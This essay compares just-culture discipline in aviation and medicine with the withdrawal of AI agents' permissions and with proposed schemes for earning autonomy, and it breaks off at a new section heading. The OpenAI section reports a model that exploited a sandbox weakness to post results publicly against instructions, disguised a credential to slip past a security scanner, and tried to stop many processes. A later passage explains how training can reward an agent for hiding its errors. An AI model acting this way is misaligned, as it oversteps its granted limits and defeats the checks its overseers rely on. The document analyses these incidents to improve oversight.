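In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the British psychologist James Reason (1997) argued against both punishing every unsafe act and forgiving every one. Blanket punishment would be unfair because even the best people make errors. Blanket forgiveness would fail because workers usually know which colleagues habitually break rules, and they lose respect for a system that ignores it. Reason estimated from experience that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

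Under Reason's method, the investigator first asks of each unsafe act whether the person intended harm, was working under the influence of alcohol or drugs, or knowingly broke a workable rule. If not, the investigator applies the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, and asks whether someone else with similar qualifications and experience, seeing events as they unfolded, would have acted differently. If the answer is probably no, blaming the individual only distracts from whatever would lead the next person to do the same.

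A person who fails the test is not always mostly to blame. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A well-trained colleague would not have wired it that way, but the technician had largely taught himself, so Reason treats the error as mostly the system's fault.

David Marx's *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001) brought the idea to American hospital executives. Marx had worked as an aircraft engineer before he trained as a lawyer. By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he was sorting behaviour into three kinds. The examples below are illustrative.

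| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | Console the nurse and change the labels or storage |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut that seems safe or justified | A nurse skips an identity check because she knows the patient | Coach the nurse and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour: conscious disregard of a serious, unjustifiable risk | A surgeon operates while drunk | Punish, which may include dismissal |

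The middle category is the hardest to handle. In one of Marx's scenarios, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To turn them off quickly, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, as the rules require. She labels another patient's tube by mistake, and her patient has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. She broke the rule deliberately but did not recognise the danger. If the hospital disciplines every deliberate violation, the next worker may claim to have followed the procedure, and the hospital will not find out why people label tubes elsewhere.

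Marx wants managers to judge the choice and ignore the outcome. One Texas hospital had instead scored nurses' medication errors largely by outcome. An error earned 5 points if it caused no harm and 70 if the patient died, and more than 55 points could lead to dismissal. A careful nurse could lose her job over one slip, while an intoxicated nurse who hurt nobody might get only coaching or a written warning.

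A manager can also take someone off a task without punishing them. Marx recommends considering this after repeated errors, which may come from a badly designed task or from trouble in the person's life. A residency programme could likewise move a trainee from supervision level 4 back to level 3 without finding them at fault.

### Immunity for pilots who report

In aviation, pilots can gain protection from punishment by reporting their own violations. The FAA began a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, according to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects the reports and removes the names. Under the terms that Reason quotes, pilots who broke a rule could avoid a fine or suspension by reporting the violation within 10 days. The violation had to be inadvertent and could not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot needed a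 clean enforcement record for the previous five years. The programme received more than 30,000 reports in 1995.

Airlines run similar schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that the committee responds with corrective action instead of discipline. FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) gives the committee discretion over late reports, so an employee who misses the deadline may still be protected.

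The FAA also applies this approach to violations that the agency itself discovers. The FAA (2021) says its goal is to return a certificate holder to full compliance by the most effective means and prevent a repeat. The current policy is the *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022). According to Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, inspectors can correct a problem on the spot or require remedial training, but the agency still suspends certificates and imposes civil penalties, particularly for intentional violations. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports more than 44,000 of these milder compliance actions since October 2015. This count is evidence that inspectors use the policy, but it doesn't measure whether the policy has made flying safer.

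There is some evidence that people report more when they feel protected, though reports help only if someone acts on them. British Airways promised not to discipline staff who reported incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee would have acted as they did. Reason notes that reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number graded severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Other safety work at the airline may have contributed. In a Swedish study of workplace accidents, however, a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from staff but no significant drop in accidents.

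### Conditions, suspension and erasure

Licensing bodies have several options short of ending a career. In the UK, the General Medical Council investigates doctors, and an independent tribunal decides the most serious cases. The tribunal exists to protect the public, maintain confidence in the profession and uphold its standards, not to punish doctors.

| Sanction | What it means | Route back |
|---|---|---|
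| Conditions | The doctor may work within limits, such as close supervision, for up to three years | A later tribunal lifts, changes or extends them |
| Suspension | The doctor may not practise for up to 12 months | A review tribunal decides whether the doctor is safe to return |
| Erasure | The doctor loses registration | The doctor may apply for restoration after five years |

US state boards have similar powers and can order remediation, meaning retraining followed by reassessment. The FAA can make a pilot retake a test when it doubts the pilot's competence. If it revokes a pilot's certificate, the pilot must normally wait a year and then pass the tests again. Boards sometimes revoke a license without first ordering remediation, as Missouri's did with the engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways.

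To return to practice after an error, a doctor has to earn trust again by showing insight into the error, evidence of new learning and a record of safe work. A suspended doctor cannot build that record by treating patients. Conditions on practice solve this by letting the doctor work under supervision.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, came to Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011 with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a senior paediatric trainee, had recently returned from maternity leave. She was covering for an absent colleague, the consultant was teaching elsewhere until the afternoon, and a computer failure delayed blood results.

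Bawa-Garba treated Jack for gastroenteritis, but he had pneumonia that had led to sepsis. Hours passed before she saw his chest X-ray and prescribed antibiotics. That afternoon she told the consultant about worrying blood results but did not ask him to examine the boy, and he did not. She had left Jack's usual heart medicine off his chart without making clear that nobody should give it, and he later received it. When Jack collapsed, she briefly stopped the resuscitation because she mistook him for a child with a do-not-resuscitate order. Experts concluded that the pause did not change the outcome.

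| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | A jury convicts Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter; she later receives a suspended two-year prison sentence |
| June 2017 | A medical tribunal suspends her for 12 months |
| January 2018 | The High Court orders her erasure after the GMC appeals |
| August 2018 | The Court of Appeal restores the suspension |
| April 2019 | A tribunal lets her return to work under conditions |

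The two courts disagreed about how much the hospital's failings should count after a conviction. The High Court held that the tribunal had given too little weight to the jury's verdict on her personal responsibility. The Court of Appeal held that the jury had decided whether she was guilty, while the tribunal had to decide what the public now needed. The court ruled that a manslaughter conviction did not require erasure, and that the tribunal could consider her otherwise good record, her retraining and the conditions that day.

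Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's written reflections against her. UK trainees have to write such notes about cases that went badly. Her defence organisation said the training portfolio had not been part of the evidence at her trial, but some doctors still announced that they would write less candidly or stop writing reflections. In June 2018, a government review led by Norman Williams recommended removing the GMC's power to demand reflective notes and its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. Courts would still be able to obtain the notes.

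### RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. On 26 December 2017 she went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. Vaught could not find the drug under Murphey's name in the electronic medicine cabinet, which listed it by its generic name. She used an override to search all the drugs, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix, and its cap carried a warning. She gave Murphey the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

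Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as colleagues identified it. The hospital dismissed her but did not report the error to regulators as it should have, and federal inspectors learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Tennessee's health department at first decided not to act against her licence, but reversed that decision after prosecutors charged her in 2019. The nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

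Reason's questions have different answers for different parts of this case. Overrides were common at Vanderbilt, so many of Vaught's peers would probably have used one too, but fewer would have prepared and injected the drug without reading the label. Similarly, another trainee might well have fallen behind on Bawa-Garba's ward, but it is harder to say whether one would have recognised the sepsis or insisted that the consultant examine the boy. Reason applies his questions to one act at a time because a single verdict on the whole episode would hide these differences.

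The Vaught case threatened error reporting more directly than the Bawa-Garba case did, because prosecutors used Vaught's own statements to investigators. The American Nurses Association warned that criminal charges would discourage nurses from admitting errors. In 2024 Kentucky protected health workers from criminal liability for most errors, with exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

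The alarm after both cases shows what doctors and nurses feared, but not how many fewer errors they reported. A decline would be hard to measure because so few errors were reported before. Marx cites testimony to Congress in the 1990s that hospital incident systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors.

### Too lenient or too vague

Some safety experts think hospitals have excused too much. In 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors who repeatedly ignore well-established safety rules, such as cleaning their hands, should face penalties. By then, hospitals had spent years making those rules easier to follow. Marx, who shares some of this concern, told PSNet that hand hygiene compliance could be as low as 60 per cent, and that a hospital that calls a practice reckless must then act on it.

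Other critics object that nobody can say where the line between risky and reckless falls. Marx concedes that local culture determines where it falls. If most surgeons skip a safety check, the hospital tends to treat skipping it as normal. He also found that hospital staff held "radically different views" of a doctor and a nurse who broke the same hygiene rule. Marx's categories have also changed, from four kinds of blameworthy conduct in 2001 to five behaviours in 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021).

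The substitution test has the same weakness. If all the peers consulted take the same dangerous shortcut, they will honestly say they would have done the same. The test then correctly excuses the individual, but the shortcut stays in place unless managers investigate further. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* adds that leaders may define the three behaviours correctly but still have personnel policies that punish people in ways that discourage learning.

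Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that the important question is who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A manager who draws it may be judging a nurse for coping with a shortage that the manager created. Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which starts with the questions of who was harmed, what they need and who must provide it. His chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* also sets out the opposing view that without a line "anything goes", which damages morale and gives people little reason to report.

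After an error, it helps to decide whether a surgeon may keep operating separately from deciding who is to blame. A hospital can restrict the surgeon at once to protect patients, investigate the causes, and leave blame until it knows more. Dekker is right that a flow chart cannot make a biased manager fair, but someone still has to decide whether the surgeon may operate tomorrow, and restorative meetings alone are not enough to make that decision.

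### How OpenAI withdrew and restored a model's access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a comparable withdrawal of authority from an AI model. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

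In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, which is why approving actions one at a time was not enough. OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
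- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out. Marx would object if the rating depended on the timeout, because the model's choice was the same whether or not the command worked.

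OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI also built the safeguards, graded the misses and decided when to bring the model back.

Later pauses were broader. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI announced work on stronger monitoring and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months and that it expected more.

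Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported fixing the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume, whereas a suspended doctor has to convince a tribunal.

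Developers have also held models back before release, which is closer to delaying a promotion than to suspending a licence. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident had caused it.

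### Where withdrawal works differently for a model

Punishing recklessness makes sense partly because people who knowingly take risks can decide to stop. A model has no career to protect, and other models do not become more careful when one loses access. Lowering a model's score in training can change its behaviour, but it does so by adjusting the model's weights, so it is closer to remediation than deterrence. The threat of penalties can still influence the companies that deploy agents and the staff who set their permissions.

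Suspending one surgeon leaves the others free to work. But copies of a model share its flaws, so after a serious incident, an operator should restrict all the copies that do similar work until the operator finds the cause. If the cause is one team's instructions or tools, the copies used by other teams can return to work sooner.

Operators can run the substitution test to help find the cause of an error, though not to decide blame. They put a different model in the same scaffold and replay the situation 100 times. If both models often delete the wrong file, the instructions or tools are probably at fault. If only the original does, its weights are the likelier cause. Even if every model does badly, that is no reason to let any of them continue.

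Withdrawal is also much faster for AI agents. Bawa-Garba's case took eight years from the boy's death to the decision that she could return, while an operator can often bring back an older model the same day. OpenAI can now stop a research job within 35 seconds, according to a Russian-language report in The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Operators can therefore reasonably withdraw permission on weaker evidence than a medical tribunal would need. But a rollback does not undo what the agent has done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

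Fixing a model can also make it worse at tasks it used to do well. A doctor who studies sepsis after a mistake is unlikely to get worse at stitching wounds, but retraining changes weights that a model uses for many tasks. Added safeguards can cause problems too, and OpenAI had to adjust its new monitor because it interrupted too much legitimate work. An operator should therefore repeat the tests the old version passed, as well as the one it failed, and then restore permissions in steps.

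### What honest error reports from an agent would require

OpenAI's model openly described disguising the credential, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, but did it anyway. Such disclosure is useful to investigators, but an agent with good judgment would have stopped at the block and asked. Disclosure also prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can intervene in time.

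An agent does not need immunity as a pilot does, but its training can still reward it for hiding errors. Suppose trainers deduct 10 points for any error they know about, and they discover half of the errors the agent doesn't report. The agent loses 10 points if it reports an error, but only 5 on average if it hides one. For honesty to score better, the penalty for a hidden error that trainers discover must exceed the penalty for a reported one divided by the chance of discovery, which here means more than 20 points. If a more capable model hides errors better and trainers discover only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 100 points.

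Trainers can instead score a model's admission of errors separately from its answer, much as NASA's reporting programme is separate from the FAA's power to punish. OpenAI researchers tested a version of this in December 2025. They asked a model to report on its main answer after giving it and scored the report only for honesty, so an admission could not lower the answer's score. The method still depends on a grader that can tell whether the admission is accurate and complete.

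The agent also has to recognise its own errors, so someone must define what counts as an error, including actions that succeeded but exceeded the user's instructions. Marx observed that employees first report broken equipment, then colleagues' mistakes, then their own errors. They report their own deliberate violations only in a mature system. Similarly, an agent that always reports a failed tool may not report that it worked around a restriction, so testers should check that it reports both.

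Operators should check the agent's reports against logs it cannot alter. British Airways did something similar by scanning flight recorders for unsafe events while keeping crews' names from management. Testers could measure the agent's honesty by setting up 100 tasks in which they know it has exceeded its instructions, and counting how many of the violations it reports without prompting. They would also need to count false confessions, which make it harder for supervisors to tell which reports matter.

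## Schemes that let a software agent earn permissions

An operator who widens an agent's permissions in steps needs a rule for when to take the next step. Most people who use agents have no such rule and check less as they get used to the tool. Researchers and companies have begun to propose schemes that tie each step to evidence. Most of that evidence is about how often people accept the agent's work, with little about the agent's judgment.

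### How users extend trust without a scheme

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the increase may come from users changing a setting they had never liked.

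Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. The study does not measure whether they stepped in before any damage was done.

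These figures measure the user's experience rather than the agent's. A surgical resident who has done 750 procedures has had 750 chances to improve, but a user's 750th session may run on a different model from the first. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the tool from the start.

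Anthropic argues that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. An agent that fails half of such tasks is hardly ready to do them alone. A gap between ability and permission is also normal in medicine, and doesn't by itself show that supervisors are too cautious.

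The study also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Hospitals, by contrast, generally watch residents more closely on difficult cases. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

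Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an agent may take many actions to finish one job. If each job took 100 actions and the irreversible ones were spread randomly, about 55 per cent of jobs would include at least one. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

All these data came from Anthropic, and its own model, Claude, classified the actions. Privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records by hand. In their checks, Claude's classifications sometimes included human involvement where there was none, so actual supervision may be lower than the reported level.

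Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is the study's one hint about the agent's judgment. A sensible trainee would do the same, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

### Five levels defined by the person's role

A formal scheme needs levels for the agent to move between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, based on what the agent's user does. It illustrates each level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

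| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work | Suggests searches and summarises reports that the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice when the agent asks | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further |
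| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and approves consequential actions | Chooses the data itself, but asks for passwords and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or shut the agent down | Delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so the same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple calculations.

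Level 4 depends heavily on both the user's attention and the agent's judgment. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can keep users from approving requests without considering them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An attending down the corridor similarly relies on a resident to judge which decisions need approval. If an agent at level 4 needs only a quick click to do something harmful, it may be little safer than one at level 5.

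Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with evidence that the agent never acts above a stated level. The outside body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate that other developers and their agents could read. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed.

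Such a certificate would limit how independently an agent acts, but it would not show that the agent consults its user at the right moments or acts sensibly in between. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose certification to stop online platforms from refusing users' agents that meet conditions such as clear authorisation and auditable records, but those conditions do not test judgment either.

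Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to work out an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more help in each round until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, an agent that completes 82 per cent of tasks alone but 93 per cent when a user can approve or reject its actions would be at level 4. Because the procedure measures only task success, an agent that completed 95 per cent of tasks alone would reach level 5, even if it failed the other 5 per cent by deleting files when it should have asked.

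### Promotion in the Digital Apprentice

Feng's levels describe degrees of autonomy but do not specify what an agent must do to move up. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, set out rules for moving up in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). Their design is for an agent that learns how one professional works. The agent has a separate tier for each skill, just as a trainee has a separate entrustment level for each activity.

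| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe, without producing any work | Guides what the agent infers |
| L0 | Produce drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Prepare work for real use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2 | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

To move from Pre-L0 to L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on how often people correct its work, measured over a "window" of consecutive outputs for one skill:

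Correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

The agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. Its correction rate is at or below a set limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set proportion of outputs in the window reach the required score.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

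Suppose an agent at L1 drafts replies to customer complaints, and each window contains 50 replies. As illustrative thresholds, the company allows corrections to at most 5 per cent of replies and requires at least 90 per cent to pass the quality scorer. Over four windows, the reviewer corrects 9, 6, 4 and 2 replies, so the correction rate falls from 18 per cent to 4 per cent. The scorer passes 47 of the last 50 replies, or 94 per cent. The agent now meets the first three conditions, but it stays at L1 until a manager authorises L2.

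Demotion needs no authorisation. The software withdraws a tier if the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if new requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. If the company sets the demotion limit at 10 per cent and people correct 6 of the next 50 replies, the agent loses L2 at once. To regain it, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary demotion takes some reviewing time, while a mistaken promotion can harm a customer. It also guards against the promotion by default that ten Cate and Taylor saw in medical training.

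However, fifty replies is not much evidence. An agent with a long-run correction rate of 10 per cent, twice the company's limit, still has about an 11 per cent chance of needing two or fewer corrections in a given window. With 200 replies per window, its chance of staying within the 5 per cent limit falls to about 1 per cent.

Under the formula as written, the first condition also prevents the promotion of an agent that needs no corrections in any window, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. The condition suits a trainee who starts badly and improves. The Digital Apprentice can improve too, because the software stores each correction and includes relevant ones in later requests to the model. But a company that starts with a very good model would need to waive the condition.

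Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each part. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them on six qualities, including whether they gave a realistic next step and stayed within safe limits. The average score was 0.717 out of 1 when the model could only look up the professional's documents. It rose to 0.957 after the researchers turned those documents into explicit guidance on method and style. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the separate score for giving a realistic next step was 0.770, a weakness that the average mostly hid.

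The pilot tested the quality of the agent's output. It did not test whether the promotion rules remove supervision at the right time, and no agent in it earned or lost a tier. An AI judge scored the answers before any person had checked them, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

### Why a low correction rate can mislead

Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice. Leaving aside unnecessary corrections, the correction rate is therefore the agent's error rate multiplied by the proportion of errors that reviewers catch.

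Suppose the agent drafting complaint replies makes a mistake in 10 of every 50. If the reviewer catches 9 of those mistakes when careful but only 2 when tired, the correction rate falls from 18 per cent to 4 per cent. These are the rates in the first and last windows of the example above, so the reviewer's declining attention could explain all of the agent's apparent improvement. The risk is realistic, given that most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let a clearly dangerous command through.

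Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend monitoring reviewers, with occasional planted mistakes as a check. If a reviewer catches only 3 of 10 planted mistakes, a correction rate of 4 per cent suggests a true error rate of about 13 per cent. But the promotion formula does not account for how attentive the reviewer is. A company could correct this by ignoring any window in which the reviewer missed too many planted mistakes. The automatic quality scorer offers some protection, though it may miss the same errors as the agent if both rely on similar models.

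Professionals also make corrections for reasons of taste. They may rewrite an accurate reply because it sounds too formal, or leave a poor one alone because it repeats their own bad habit. If every complaint in a window is routine, a low correction rate is no evidence that the agent would stop when a customer's message suggests fraud.

The rate is even harder to interpret after promotion to L2, because people no longer review each output and so make fewer corrections whether or not the agent's work remains good. Automatic demotion then depends on problems someone happens to notice and on the software's own checks.

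### Skills, supervised hours and job grades

*The Agentic Company OS* addresses this loss of evidence by adding a level with random checks. Each skill has one of four trust levels. At "shadow", the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone and a person checks a fraction of its work. At "full", it acts freely, with audits afterwards. If an agent at the third level handles 1,000 requests and a person checks a random 5 per cent, the company still has 50 reviewed cases to help it decide whether to demote the agent.

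Only a person can raise a skill's level. A simple rule-based program, which the agents cannot edit, can lower it after a severe decline in performance. Separate code checks the level each time an action runs, so an agent manipulated by an attacker cannot give itself more authority. The check covers the type of action but not its content, so an agent with full trust to send emails could still email confidential data to the wrong person. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions therefore always need approval.

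The proposal offers a way to record and enforce trust, but does not yet specify whether changes in a skill's level should normally depend on task success, corrections or judgment. It is a position paper and includes no data from real use.

Eide and Holt's proposal for robots is more specific about evidence. Each authorisation covers one robot, one type of task and one site. To earn limited independence around residents in a care home, for instance, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. If the robot later fails to meet the conditions, it automatically drops one level. Some limits apply however good its record is, so a robot that physically assists people always needs live supervision.

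The hours and interventions mainly measure whether the robot can do routine work without help. Another condition comes closer to measuring judgment. When something goes wrong, the robot must secure anything it is holding, announce its status, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. It must do so correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. A robot that gets out of trouble by luck, without following these steps, loses credit, which matches Marx's advice to judge the choice rather than the outcome.

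This condition could conflict with the limit on interventions, because a robot that correctly stops and waits needs someone to help it. Eide and Holt count only interventions attributable to the robot's behaviour, so each site would have to decide whether help after a correct stop counts. If it does, two correct stops within 400 hours would block the robot's promotion.

Of these schemes, Eide and Holt's comes closest to testing judgment, with a score called "Safety & Constraint Adherence". An independent body would assess whether a robot recognises when it should not act, for example when a care-home resident asks it for insulin. In healthcare the score has its own minimum, so a robot cannot make up for poor judgment with good navigation. But Eide and Holt have not fully specified how to build the test scenarios, how to score them or how closely assessors must agree. They also describe their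 promotion thresholds as proposals that still need testing.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US nonprofit that publishes security guidance, named the levels in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) after job grades.

| Level | What the agent may do | Time and performance needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Starting level |
| Junior | Recommend actions that a person must approve | 2 weeks as an Intern |
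| Senior | Act within limits, then notify people | 4 weeks as a Junior, with over 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Principal | Act alone within one domain and refer unusual cases to people | 8 weeks as a Senior, with over 99% accuracy |

For each promotion, the agent also needs a security review, evidence of business value, a record free of critical incidents and formal approval from named managers. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. Only promotion to Principal requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. A Senior agent could therefore act without prior approval even though no one had tested it this way.

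An agent could meet the 95 per cent threshold mainly because its reviewers accept almost everything, a weakness the threshold shares with a correction rate. Claude Code users, for example, approve the vast majority of permission prompts. The alliance names approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level, but its promotion rules do not adjust for it.

Requiring a minimum number of weeks also resembles the fixed terms of medical training. In four weeks, one agent might make 10 recommendations and another 10,000. Eight weeks without a critical incident can be luck. An agent that causes a critical incident every eight weeks on average has about a 37 per cent chance of going eight weeks without one.

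The alliance describes an unnamed hospital IT team that followed these steps with an internal agent. People approved more than 95 per cent of the agent's recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent starts acting on its own, so it gives no evidence of how well the agent behaved without approval. Even so, the alliance announced in April 2026 that it had acquired the framework, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026). In June, the alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) built the four levels into its guidance on governing agents.

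### Trust as a single score

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a more automated approach that uses services AWS sells. Software scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, efficiency 15 per cent, and safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with audits afterwards.

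A combined score can hide a serious weakness. An agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 90, enough for the second-highest tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that scores below it. AWS also requires an agent to score at least 5 points above the bottom of a tier to enter it, so that agents don't move back and forth between tiers. The second-highest tier starts at 71, so an agent needs 76 to enter but stays until its score falls below 71.

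AWS also plants test cases among the agent's live work and checks which tools it uses and in what order. The test cases could test judgment if the correct response were sometimes to stop or ask. Under another rule, if reviewers reject 30 per cent of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70. This limit has little effect if reviewers stop reading the proposals, because they will then reject almost nothing.

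| Scheme | What a permission level applies to | Evidence for promotion | What that mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Low and falling correction rate; quality scores | Correction rate |
| *The Agentic Company OS* | One skill | Left open | Not specified |
| Eide and Holt | One robot, task type and site | Supervised hours, few interventions, correct responses to problems | Task success, with some evidence of judgment |
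| Cloud Security Alliance | One agent | Time, accepted recommendations, incident record | Task success, as judged by reviewers |
| AWS | One agent | Combined score over 50 actions | Task success and rule-following |

Granting a permission level to a whole agent is riskier than granting it for a single skill. An agent that has sorted support tickets well for two months could gain the right to issue refunds, which it has never done, unless the operator also restricts its tools. Medical programmes avoid this by entrusting each activity separately.

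None of these five proposals includes data on how agents performed after promotion. An operator could collect such data by having reviewers check random samples of an agent's work from before and after its promotion, without telling them which was which. The samples would need to include planted cases in which the agent should have stopped.

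## Clinical AI under supervised practice, and proposals to license it

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic has assessed real patients' requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. At first, a physician checks every renewal it recommends, and the state plans to reduce the checks if the system proves safe. Physicians and medical educators have also proposed governing medical AI more generally, by entrusting it with tasks as they entrust trainees and by licensing it as states license doctors.

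### Entrusting AI tools like trainees

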